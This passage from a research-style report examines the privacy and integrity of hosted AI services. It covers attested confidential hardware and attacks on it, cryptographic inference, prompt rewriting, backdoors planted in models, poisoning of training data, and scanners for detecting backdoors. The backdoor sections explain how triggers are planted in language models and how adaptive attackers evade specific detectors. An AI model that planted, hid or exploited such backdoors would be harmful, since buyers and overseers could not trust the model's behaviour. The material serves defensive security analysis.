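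1. During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a secret signing key into the GPU, where no software can read it.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor and the GPU sign reports on their software and settings.
4. The construction company's software checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, and compares the fingerprints with those of a version it has approved.
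5. If everything matches, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the checked machine can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes much the same sequence, ending with the release of the key that unlocks the model's parameters. The check can therefore also protect a provider's model from the cloud company that owns the machines. It usually happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

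The company can use a matching fingerprint to confirm which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. Somebody still has to read the source code, confirm that it produces the same fingerprint, and look for ways it could store prompts or send them elsewhere.

### What protected hardware costs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown below 7% for most queries when the same models run with protection on rather than off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the slowdown was 6.85% on the H100 chip and 8.84% on the H200. The wait for the first token grew by up to 26%, from 42 to 52 milliseconds, which is too small a difference to notice.

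Protection caused almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100, but the test was unusually slow to begin with. The chip produced only about 2.5 tokens a second, while Zhu and colleagues put the minimum for comfortable reading at about six. Protection mainly slows data transfers between the processor and the GPU, and that delay is less noticeable when the calculation itself is slow.

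Other benchmarks give different figures for the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% between normal and protected speed for two models on a cloud machine. Those percentages are relative to the slower, protected speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-tuned software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. With protection on, sending each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes longer, so programs that send many small instructions slow down the most. In a synthetic test, protection made a program 2.41 times slower when it sent its instructions one by one, and 1.04 times slower when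 it bundled them. Differences in software may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the benchmarks.

Employees of Phala, which sells access to models on protected hardware, led the Hopper study, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, another company in this business. None of the three studies tests whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

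### Services that use protected hardware

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Under Apple's rules, a device will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple records each release in a log that it can add to but not secretly alter. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for the company's engineers, even during an emergency, and requires that nobody can attack one chosen user without trying to break into the whole system.

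Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that this design is limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A user who does not trust Apple therefore gains little from a report signed with those keys.

In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components there need attestation from at least two independent vendors. This should make a false attestation harder to produce, although Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple was phasing in the full protections during a summer preview.

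Business customers now have similar offers. Cohere added protected hardware to its Model Vault in September 2026. Kerner reports that the company plans to publish the software that serves the model so auditors can check whether it leaks data. OpenAI began testing its Private Inference with a small group of customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

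### Failures around the hardware

Protected hardware helps only if the provider turns it on. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Phala offers only protected hardware, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

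The construction company could run a small version of Moore's test by putting a fake password in a document and setting an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use it. That would detect a thief who tries the password, but not one who only reads the contracts.

At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code in November even though the protection was on. The weakness was in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, which NEAR AI ran inside the protected machine without setting an administrator password. An accurate attestation would have listed SGLang with the weakness still in it. Volunteer reviewers had flagged the missing password in August but didn't find the other steps the attacker used.

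A reseller can also undermine the protection. Venice sells access to such services with what it calls end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the message. Venice's server rewrites that key on every request, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on.

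### Physical attacks on protected machines

In 2025 two groups published attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let a person with access to the inside of a server defeat the protection cheaply. Both attacks use a small device placed between the memory modules and the rest of the machine. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. The TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000.

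*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer cannot read that text directly, but can recognise repeats and use them to infer the data. Older Intel chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

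Chuang and colleagues used the weakness on machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Whoever holds such a key can sign a false report for a different machine. The team also ran programs on GPUs without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The construction company could therefore carry out every step of the check correctly and still send its contracts to a machine where anyone at the provider can read them.

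Intel has said that a software update cannot fix the encryption on existing chips. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) excludes physical attacks of this kind from the technology's guarantees, and AMD takes the same position. That exclusion is reasonable for a company protecting itself against hackers who get into a cloud machine over the network, but it is a serious limitation for a customer who wants protection from the operator, because the operator can open the server.

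The guarantee is stronger if the provider rents its machines in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, because a dishonest provider would then need help from the cloud company's staff. Some services now verify where a machine is, or accept only processors on an approved list. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its system. With these measures, customers partly trust whoever guards the building instead of the chip.

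Guards do not stop every attack, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. A customer can refuse attestation reports from those chips, but that helps only with known flaws. Outsiders have trouble looking for new flaws in GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

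### Computing on disguised numbers

Cryptographic inference is meant to hide the customer's data without relying on a sealed machine. One common method, secret sharing, splits each number in the prompt into random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server.

Suppose one layer of a tiny model multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. For the inputs 5 and 2, the answer is 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23. The servers keep only the last two digits of every number, so 105 becomes 5. The customer splits 5 into two shares by picking 62 at random as the first, which makes the second 43, because 62 + 43 = 105. It splits 2 into 17 and 85 in the same way.

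| | Share of 5 | Share of 2 | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 62 | 17 | 3 × 62 + 4 × 17 = 254 → 54 |
| Server B | 43 | 85 | 3 × 43 + 4 × 85 = 469 → 69 |
| Sum | 105 → 5 | 102 → 2 | 54 + 69 = 123 → 23 |

The customer adds the two outputs and gets the right answer. Each server sees only random numbers, and the servers do not need to communicate. This works for any linear step, meaning one that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds.

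It fails as soon as the model does something else, such as squaring the result. The correct square is 23² = 529, or 29. Server A gets 54² = 2,916, or 16, and server B gets 69² = 4,761, or 61. Their sum is 77, because

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

and neither server knows both *a* and *b*.

The servers can get around this with a random number prepared in advance, say r = 41, and its square, 1,681, or 81. They hold both only as shares. Each server subtracts its share of r from its share of 23, and they exchange the results. This reveals d = 23 − 41 = −18, which the counter shows as 82. Because r is random, d gives nothing away about 23. The servers can now work out their shares of

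d² + 2dr + r² = 24 + 24 + 81 = 129 → 29

since d is public and multiplying a share by a public number is a linear step. One multiplication has cost them an exchange of messages and a fresh random number.

A language model needs more than squares. It uses exponentials and division to decide how much attention to give each earlier word, and other steps use similarly awkward functions. *PUMA* (2023) replaces these functions with polynomials, which consist of multiplications and additions. The servers still have to exchange messages in every layer for every token.

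*PUMA* was the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, and took about five minutes per token. A 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Without any protection, a model of similar size produced about 132 tokens a second on an H100 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which is roughly 40,000 times faster, though on different hardware.

More recent work has improved parts of the method. SHAFT keeps the number of message exchanges fixed for two of the hardest functions, and BumbleBee runs a 7-billion-parameter model with only two parties instead of PUMA's three servers. But Zhou and colleagues, who searched for work up to June 2026, report no faster time than PUMA's for a model that size, and say the delay is still orders of magnitude above normal. Their sample includes few recent papers, so faster systems may exist, but even one a thousand times faster than PUMA would generate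 only about three tokens a second.

PUMA's guarantee also depends on the servers following the protocol and not pooling their shares. In the toy example, two servers that pooled their shares would immediately recover the 5 and the 2.

### Rewriting the prompt

A customer whose provider offers neither protection can still change what it sends. Some tools replace each sensitive word with another word chosen at random, with similar words more likely. Word-level differential privacy limits how much the replacement reveals. For any two possible original words *w* and *w′* and any replacement *z*,

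P(w → z) ≤ e^(ε·d(w, w′)) × P(w′ → z)

Here d measures how different the two original words are in meaning, and ε, the privacy budget, sets how much the tool may reveal. With ε = 1, two words at a distance of 1 produce any given replacement with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 2.7. At a distance of 5, the factor can reach 148. The provider therefore has trouble telling similar words apart but can often tell what kind of word was replaced.

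Replacing words with similar ones before a query is sent works well for names, because one street name is much like another. If an employee asks "Can we claim the penalty from Dunmore Roofing for the leak at Harbour Street?", the tool might send "Could we seek the fine from Kestrel Plumbing for the damage at Mill Road?" The provider doesn't learn who is involved, but it can still tell that a building company is in dispute with a contractor over defective work.

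Clues also add up across a sentence. If ten words each favour one topic over another by a factor of 2.7, together they favour it by a factor of about 22,000. A contract contains thousands of words on the same subject, so it provides many more clues.

Lowering ε hides more, but the replacements are further from the original meaning, so the answers get worse. The damage depends on which word is replaced. The company can change "Dunmore" back to the right name when the answer arrives, but if the tool turns a ten-year warranty into a five-year one, the model will calculate the wrong date. To limit the damage, InferDPT, one of the five rewriting tools in Zhou and colleagues' review, uses a small model on the customer's computer to repair the answer.

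Hide-and-Seek and CoGenesis keep sensitive names or part of the reasoning on the customer's computer. Neither offers a mathematical guarantee, and neither paper tests its method against an adaptive attacker, who could try to guess a hidden name from the surrounding text, such as "the firm that roofed the town's stadium in 2021."

### Who can use each approach

| | Protected hardware | Cryptographic inference | Prompt rewriting |
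|---|---|---|---|
| Who can deploy it | Provider | Provider, sometimes with other companies | Customer |
| Whom the customer still trusts | Chip makers, the authors of the code inside, and anyone who can open the server | With several servers, their operators not to pool shares | Provider, with everything the tool leaves in |
| Largest model shown | 397 billion parameters | 7 billion | Commercial services for some tools, models under 7 billion for others |
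| Main cost | Usually under 20% of speed, but up to 40% with untuned software | Minutes per token | Less accurate answers |

For a document assistant, protected hardware is the only one of these methods that hides whole contracts at a usable speed. To read them, the provider would have to tamper with a server or find a flaw in its software, rather than just open a log file. The construction company could also replace names before sending a prompt, so that less is exposed if the hardware's protection fails.

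### Guarantees that fail in combination

Protected hardware encrypts memory but does not control how long an answer takes, so a prompt cache shared between customers could still leak information through response times. NVIDIA's protected mode restricts precise timers inside the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid note, but an attacker outside the GPU can time responses with an ordinary clock.

Researchers could test whether protected hardware prevents leaks between customers by timing replies from two accounts on the same machine, with the protection on and then off. Zhou and colleagues found no such test. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, calls leaks through stored intermediate results an open problem. The question does not arise with Cohere's Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate system.

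The tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens before the model uses it, can also leak the prompt. It looks up pieces of the text in a table, and *OTRO* (2026) shows that someone who can observe which parts of the table it reads can reconstruct the exact prompt, even though the memory is encrypted. The attacker needs software access to the same machine, which an operator has. *OTRO* proposes disguising the pattern of reads. This would still reveal the number of bytes in the prompt, so the service would also have to group prompts by length.

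Combining protected hardware with cryptography might be faster than using cryptography alone. In a 2019 design called Slalom, the protected processor adds random numbers to a layer's input, sends the result to an unprotected GPU for the heavy multiplication, and then subtracts the effect of the random numbers, much as in the secret-sharing example. Only the linear steps run outside the protected processor. The data stays hidden only if the masking is sound. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a February 2026 attack that exploited flawed cryptography in a similar, partly protected system.

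A mathematical privacy guarantee can also fail when it covers only one part of a system. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines models trained with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. Developers often remove near-duplicates from the data before training, and this step can defeat the limit.

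Suppose a filter deletes every record that closely resembles another. An attacker contributes ten records that each resemble one patient's record but not each other. If the patient's record is in the collected data, the filter deletes all eleven; otherwise, it keeps the ten. The patient's presence therefore changes ten records in the training set, so a guarantee of e^ε for one record weakens to e^(10ε). With ε = 0.5, the limit rises from a factor of 1.6 to 148.

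Filters on a model's output can cause a similar problem. If a service blocks any answer that repeats its training data, a blocked answer can confirm that a text was in that data. A company that uploads its contracts for private fine-tuning should therefore ask whether the provider calculated ε only for training or for the whole system, including the filters before and after training.

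## Can a buyer trust a model that someone else trained or fine-tuned?

A company that uploads contracts to a fine-tuning service has to judge the resulting model mostly by trying it out. The traffic-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built for *BadNets* would have passed such a test, but it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

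The buyer had specified the network's structure, so the trainer could not add a second network to detect the trigger. Instead, the trainer used a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures to train the buyer's network to do its intended task and detect the trigger with the same parameters.

To test whether more training would erase the backdoor, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of an American sign classifier on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The attacker in this test only wanted the classifier to be wrong, so a lower score in the last column means a stronger attack.

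| Swedish classifier built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model, response to the trigger amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoored model without an amplified trigger classified ordinary signs more accurately than the clean model, so a buyer comparing the two would have picked it. Amplifying the trigger made the attack much stronger but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, which a careful buyer might notice.

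### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even a much closer inspection can fail. In its example, a bank pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

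"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h′* a backdoored one, and let A be any test that finishes in a feasible time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h′) = 1)| is negligible

No practical test flags backdoored models noticeably more often than honestly trained ones. In the black-box version, the test can only query the model, while the white-box version also gives it access to every parameter.

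The black-box result covers any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but a program without the key can check it. The dishonest trainer builds this check into the model, which treats small details of the input as a possible signature and changes its answer when the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the backdoored model differs from the original. An inspector who reads the parameters might still notice the check.

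The white-box result is narrower, covering two kinds of model that have a single hidden layer and start from randomly drawn numbers. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a doctored source that hides the key. Telling doctored numbers from genuine ones would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

The white-box theorem therefore does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in a production language model from an inspector with full access. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to some language models, using a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out what it does. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that this technique is far from practical,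 and that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits in that construction.

They also point out that the 2022 paper never checked whether the key gives the trainer any special power. For one of its two white-box constructions, an outsider without the key can find stronger alterations than the trainer can with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor gives the trainer a provable advantage and works in networks with many layers. The trainer gets a secret change that it can add to any input, making the input very different while barely affecting the output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect the backdoor. But the first layer has to compress *n* input numbers into *m* using a random table that stays fixed during training, and the bound on the inspector's advantage is roughly √(m/n), leaving out some factors. That is about 10% if the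 layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. The first layer of a language model is normally trained, so this result does not cover language models either.

### What a data poisoner cannot hide

All these constructions require the attacker to control the random numbers or write the parameters directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is less able to hide a backdoor.

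If an attacker can teach a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers by training it on 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training program. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either. Kaneko tested both cases on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographic.

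This result is of limited help to a buyer because the defender needs full access to the model and a supply of labelled triggers, and a buyer who has never seen the backdoor activate has no such triggers. Kaneko suggests getting them by deliberately trying to attack the model or by analysing an incident, so the proof is most useful after somebody has already used the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

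Buyers can sometimes remove a backdoor that they cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old method for using a faulty program safely. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of all questions wrong. To add 3 and 4, the buyer picks a random number, say 58, and asks three questions:

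3 + 58 = 61
4 − 58 = −54 → 46
61 + 46 = 107 → 7

The buyer never asks about 3 and 4 directly, so it doesn't matter whether the program fails on that pair. Each question has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the whole procedure fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The paper proves that similar methods, using only queries, work on backdoored models when the correct answers nearly follow a known kind of pattern, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a small decision tree. A model that estimates building costs from floor area and materials might qualify. Nobody knows such a pattern for the correct summary of a contract, so these methods do not yet help with language models.

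The 2022 paper considers two simpler remedies. A buyer can add random noise to each input, which may mask the trainer's small alteration, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger alteration. The buyer can also continue training the model for a while, but the signature-based backdoors survive this.

### How researchers test detectors

Real attackers may not use cryptography, so detectors can be useful even though they cannot catch every backdoor. BackdoorBench, a 2022 benchmark for image classifiers, ran eight published attacks against nine published defences under the same conditions. This makes the defences comparable, but the attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the defence being tested.

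TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested detectors on models the detectors' designers had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standards institute NIST trained clean and backdoored models, published some of them, and kept the others on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors for scoring, and a further hidden set of models could show whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test. The main score eventually became the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

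Two approaches to detecting backdoors did well. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but worked poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. Detectors tuned to one round of image classifiers often did badly on models from another round.

In a 2024 contest round on detecting backdoors in language models, the best entries from four teams scored a perfect 1. The evaluators then tested those entries on 12 models that NIST had left out of the contest because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some detectors still did well, but the worst did little better than guessing. These backdoors were not designed to evade detection. Their weaker triggers could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, since a trigger that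 works half the time might be enough. In an earlier round on question answering, weak backdoors were not much harder to find, and the typical score fell by less than 0.05.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored attempts at removal by

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of general ability kept)

The best entry shown for language models scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after treatment. Even that score overstates how well the entry disabled triggers, because the first factor counts as 1 for clean models, so a team earned points for leaving them alone.

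The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn by accident. For example, a model whose training images show cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Detectors sometimes flagged models with these shortcuts, so an alarm does not prove that anyone tampered with the training. The difference may matter little to a buyer, since an attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut too.

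### Scanners for language models

Triggers are hard to search for in a language model because any phrase can be one. BAIT, which won the language-model track of TrojAI according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), searches for the attacker's intended output instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model tends to complete this output once given its first token, even without the trigger. For example, a model backdoored to write "No penalty clause applies" will tend to finish that sentence after "No". BAIT therefore tries every possible first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt.

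An attacker can weaken this signal by putting pieces of the target sentence into harmless training answers. This requires changing a large part of the training data and can make the backdoor less reliable. A dishonest trainer can make these changes because they control all the data, but an outsider who plants a few documents could hardly do so.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out phrases that recur, and checks whether each one disturbs the model in ways typical of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample,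 since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 clean models about one time in 18.

Those 41 models each had a fixed output for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step, sampling text from the model, on a backdoor that responded to a topic, the Harry Potter books. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but the later steps can use only what the first step finds.

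Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and the method measures how strongly those changes act on each token. Every fine-tuned version of the same base model amplifies some tokens, so the scanner compares the suspect with a few clean versions:

z = (token's score in the suspect − average score in clean versions) / spread among clean versions

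The scanner selects the token with the highest *z* as its candidate for part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it selected "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, which were all in small models.

Khilar then attacked the scanner with knowledge of how it works. The scanner still worked against some of these attacks. When the attacker retrained the scanned layers on clean data to hide traces of the backdoor, it succeeded in 10 of 12 cases. When the attacker left the scanned layers out of the training and filled them with other changes, the scanner failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all eight models where the attacker had added the scanner's own score to the training as a penalty. With this penalty, the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

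All of these scanners except BAIT need the model's files, which is why Microsoft's does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). The construction company has no files to scan, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the scanner and report the result honestly.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, a defence that works through ordinary queries. It combines each incoming prompt with a harmful question that the model normally refuses. If the refusal disappears, the prompt probably contains a trigger. In one adaptive test, the attacker knew which harmful question BEAT used and trained the model to keep refusing it when the trigger was present. BEAT's score fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls this test unrealistic because a defender can choose from countless questions. That is a fair reply if the defender picks the question secretly,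 but an attacker could also train the model to refuse many different questions. The effect of this broader training on BEAT matters more for a real service.

### Poisoned documents and malicious files

An outsider can also plant a backdoor by publishing text that a model developer later collects. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were designed to make the models write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

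Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model in this study, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the text. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was poisoned, and a developer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. However, producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and is of little use to an attacker. The study does not establish that 250 documents could make a much larger model leave penalty clauses out of its summaries.

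Getting text into a training set can be easy. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy expired web domains that a published data set still links to and serve new content from them.

Model files can also attack the computer that opens them. According to Zhou and colleagues, a scan of Hugging Face, a website where people share models, found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading data sets. These files run their own code as soon as someone loads them. The scan traced how data from a file could reach dangerous operations. It counted only the malicious models that this technique recognised, so the total does not show how common the problem is.

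Malicious code in a model file is easier to deal with than a backdoor in the parameters. A provider can insist on file formats that hold only numbers, or open unknown files on an isolated machine. Neither precaution removes a backdoor, because a backdoored model is itself a list of numbers. But a provider that skips these precautions could expose every customer's prompts to whoever made the file.

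### When the customer supplies the training data

A provider that offers fine-tuning takes a risk because customers' training examples can weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues report that this can happen by accident, even when the examples are harmless. The construction company could fine-tune the assistant on its own contracts and end up with a model that is easier to misuse.

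Providers screen the examples that customers upload, but screening each one separately can miss harm that no single example reveals, and a customer can disguise what the examples teach. Providers could also test the finished model with the safety tests they use for their own releases. These tests should catch a general loss of safeguards, including an accidental one, but a model that misbehaves only on a trigger would pass, as the *BadNets* classifier did.

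Few defences have been tested in this setting, and Zhou and colleagues' sample contains only one aimed at customers who upload data. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors afterwards, since deliberately planted ones have survived it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites better results for a method that disturbs the model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains that behaviour away. Defenders can use this method without knowing the trigger.

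A buyer can also inspect the adapter, the small file of changes that many fine-tuning services add to a base model. PEFTGuard is a detector trained to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones, and its designers built a collection of 13,300 adapters for testing. It needs retraining for every model design. Detection may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work in which adapter detection fell from a perfect score on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

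### Proofs of correct training

A buyer could demand proof of how the trainer made the model instead of inspecting the finished model. The proof would show that an agreed program, run on agreed data with agreed starting random numbers, produced exactly these parameters. It must cover the random numbers because the white-box attack in the 2022 paper changes only those. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers generate them together, which is safe as long as one server is honest.

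The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. The trainer would have to do considerably more than the training itself requires, and training a large model is already among the most expensive computations that companies run. *ServeGuard* (2026) avoids much of this computation by proving a single property of the finished parameters, but the proof is useful only if the buyer knows which property to ask for.

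Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, requires less computation. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks that each result is close to the next saved version. The match cannot be exact because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how to start from a finished model and fabricate a training history that passes the checks, using much less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) found forgeries that took even less computation and worked in more settings, and argued that making the method provably secure requires a better understanding of how training works.

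Even a perfect proof would not rule out a backdoor, because honest training on poisoned data produces a backdoored model. The proof helps most when the buyer supplies the data and the program and only rents the machines, as a hospital might when it trains a model on its own records. The construction company pays the provider partly to choose the data, so it would also need to know where the data came from and how the provider checked them.

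## Why are shared benchmarks missing, and what would a good one need?

Anyone choosing between backdoor detectors can compare their scores in TrojAI, which tested them all on the same hidden models. No shared benchmark compares how well providers keep their customers' prompts separate, or how often different audits catch dishonest resellers. Each research team builds its own test for these problems, so readers can't tell whether a better result comes from a better method or an easier test.

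### What existing benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Systems tested | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench (2021) | Image classifiers | Accuracy on images that an attacker has slightly altered |
| ML-Doctor (2022) | Classifiers | Model copying and several privacy attacks |
| SecurityNet (2024) | Public models, mainly image classifiers | Model copying and other weaknesses |
| HarmBench (2024) | Language models | How often attacks get harmful answers |
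| JailbreakBench (2024) | Language models | Jailbreaks and defences against them, with a public ranking |
| AgentDojo (2024) | Language models that use tools | Prompt injection, and how much ordinary work the model completes |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks for language-model services deal almost exclusively with the model's behaviour. They know of no public benchmark for side channels in the serving software, service integrity or cost attacks. A partial exception is the set of 60,000 recorded exchanges that Pouryousef and colleagues present as a benchmark for traffic analysis. It covers attacks by people who watch the network, but not attacks by customers who share a machine.

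A benchmark can stay in use after its attacks have stopped working. Researchers were still running AgentDojo in 2026, although the AgentDojo attacks that Chang and colleagues tried no longer worked on a recent OpenAI model. A benchmark therefore needs maintainers who keep adding attacks as well as keep the code running.

Image benchmarks had an advantage over jailbreak benchmarks because researchers agreed on a limit to how far an attacker could change each pixel, and compared classifiers within it. The limit was artificial, since a real attacker can change whatever they like, but a classifier that failed within it was not robust. No similar limit exists for jailbreaks, which can be any text.

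The missing benchmarks would be easier to score, because tokens, dollars, requests and seconds are all countable, and a researcher who runs a simulated reseller knows exactly which answers came from a cheaper model. But building such a test requires a working service with several customers, or a reseller that cheats in realistic ways, and not just a list of prompts. Research on side channels in these services also began only recently.

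### A benchmark that detected dates

A shared benchmark can also mislead many researchers at once, as happened with membership inference attacks. Researchers test these attacks on texts that were in a model's training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Few developers publish their training data, so some tests used older texts as members and texts written after the training data's cutoff date as non-members.

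If a model's training data ends in 2022, it cannot include an article about an election in 2023. A program that labels every text mentioning 2023 as a non-member would therefore do well without querying the model. Many attacks rely on how low a probability the model assigns to a text. They can also succeed because of the texts' dates, since the model assigns low probabilities to new names and events.

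In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran a large evaluation of membership inference on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. According to Zhou and colleagues, the evaluation found that membership inference was barely better than guessing, and that many earlier successes came from differences between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't.

A simple control can reveal this mistake. If a classifier given only the texts, without access to the model, separates members from non-members 75% of the time, an attack that also scores 75% is no evidence that the model leaks anything.

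Attacks have improved since then. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, an attack that tracks how quickly a model's uncertainty falls through a text and corrects for repetition. On MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues released, CAMIA raised the share of members identified from 20.11% to 32.00%. The 2024 result therefore reflects the attacks of the time, not a limit on what attackers can learn.

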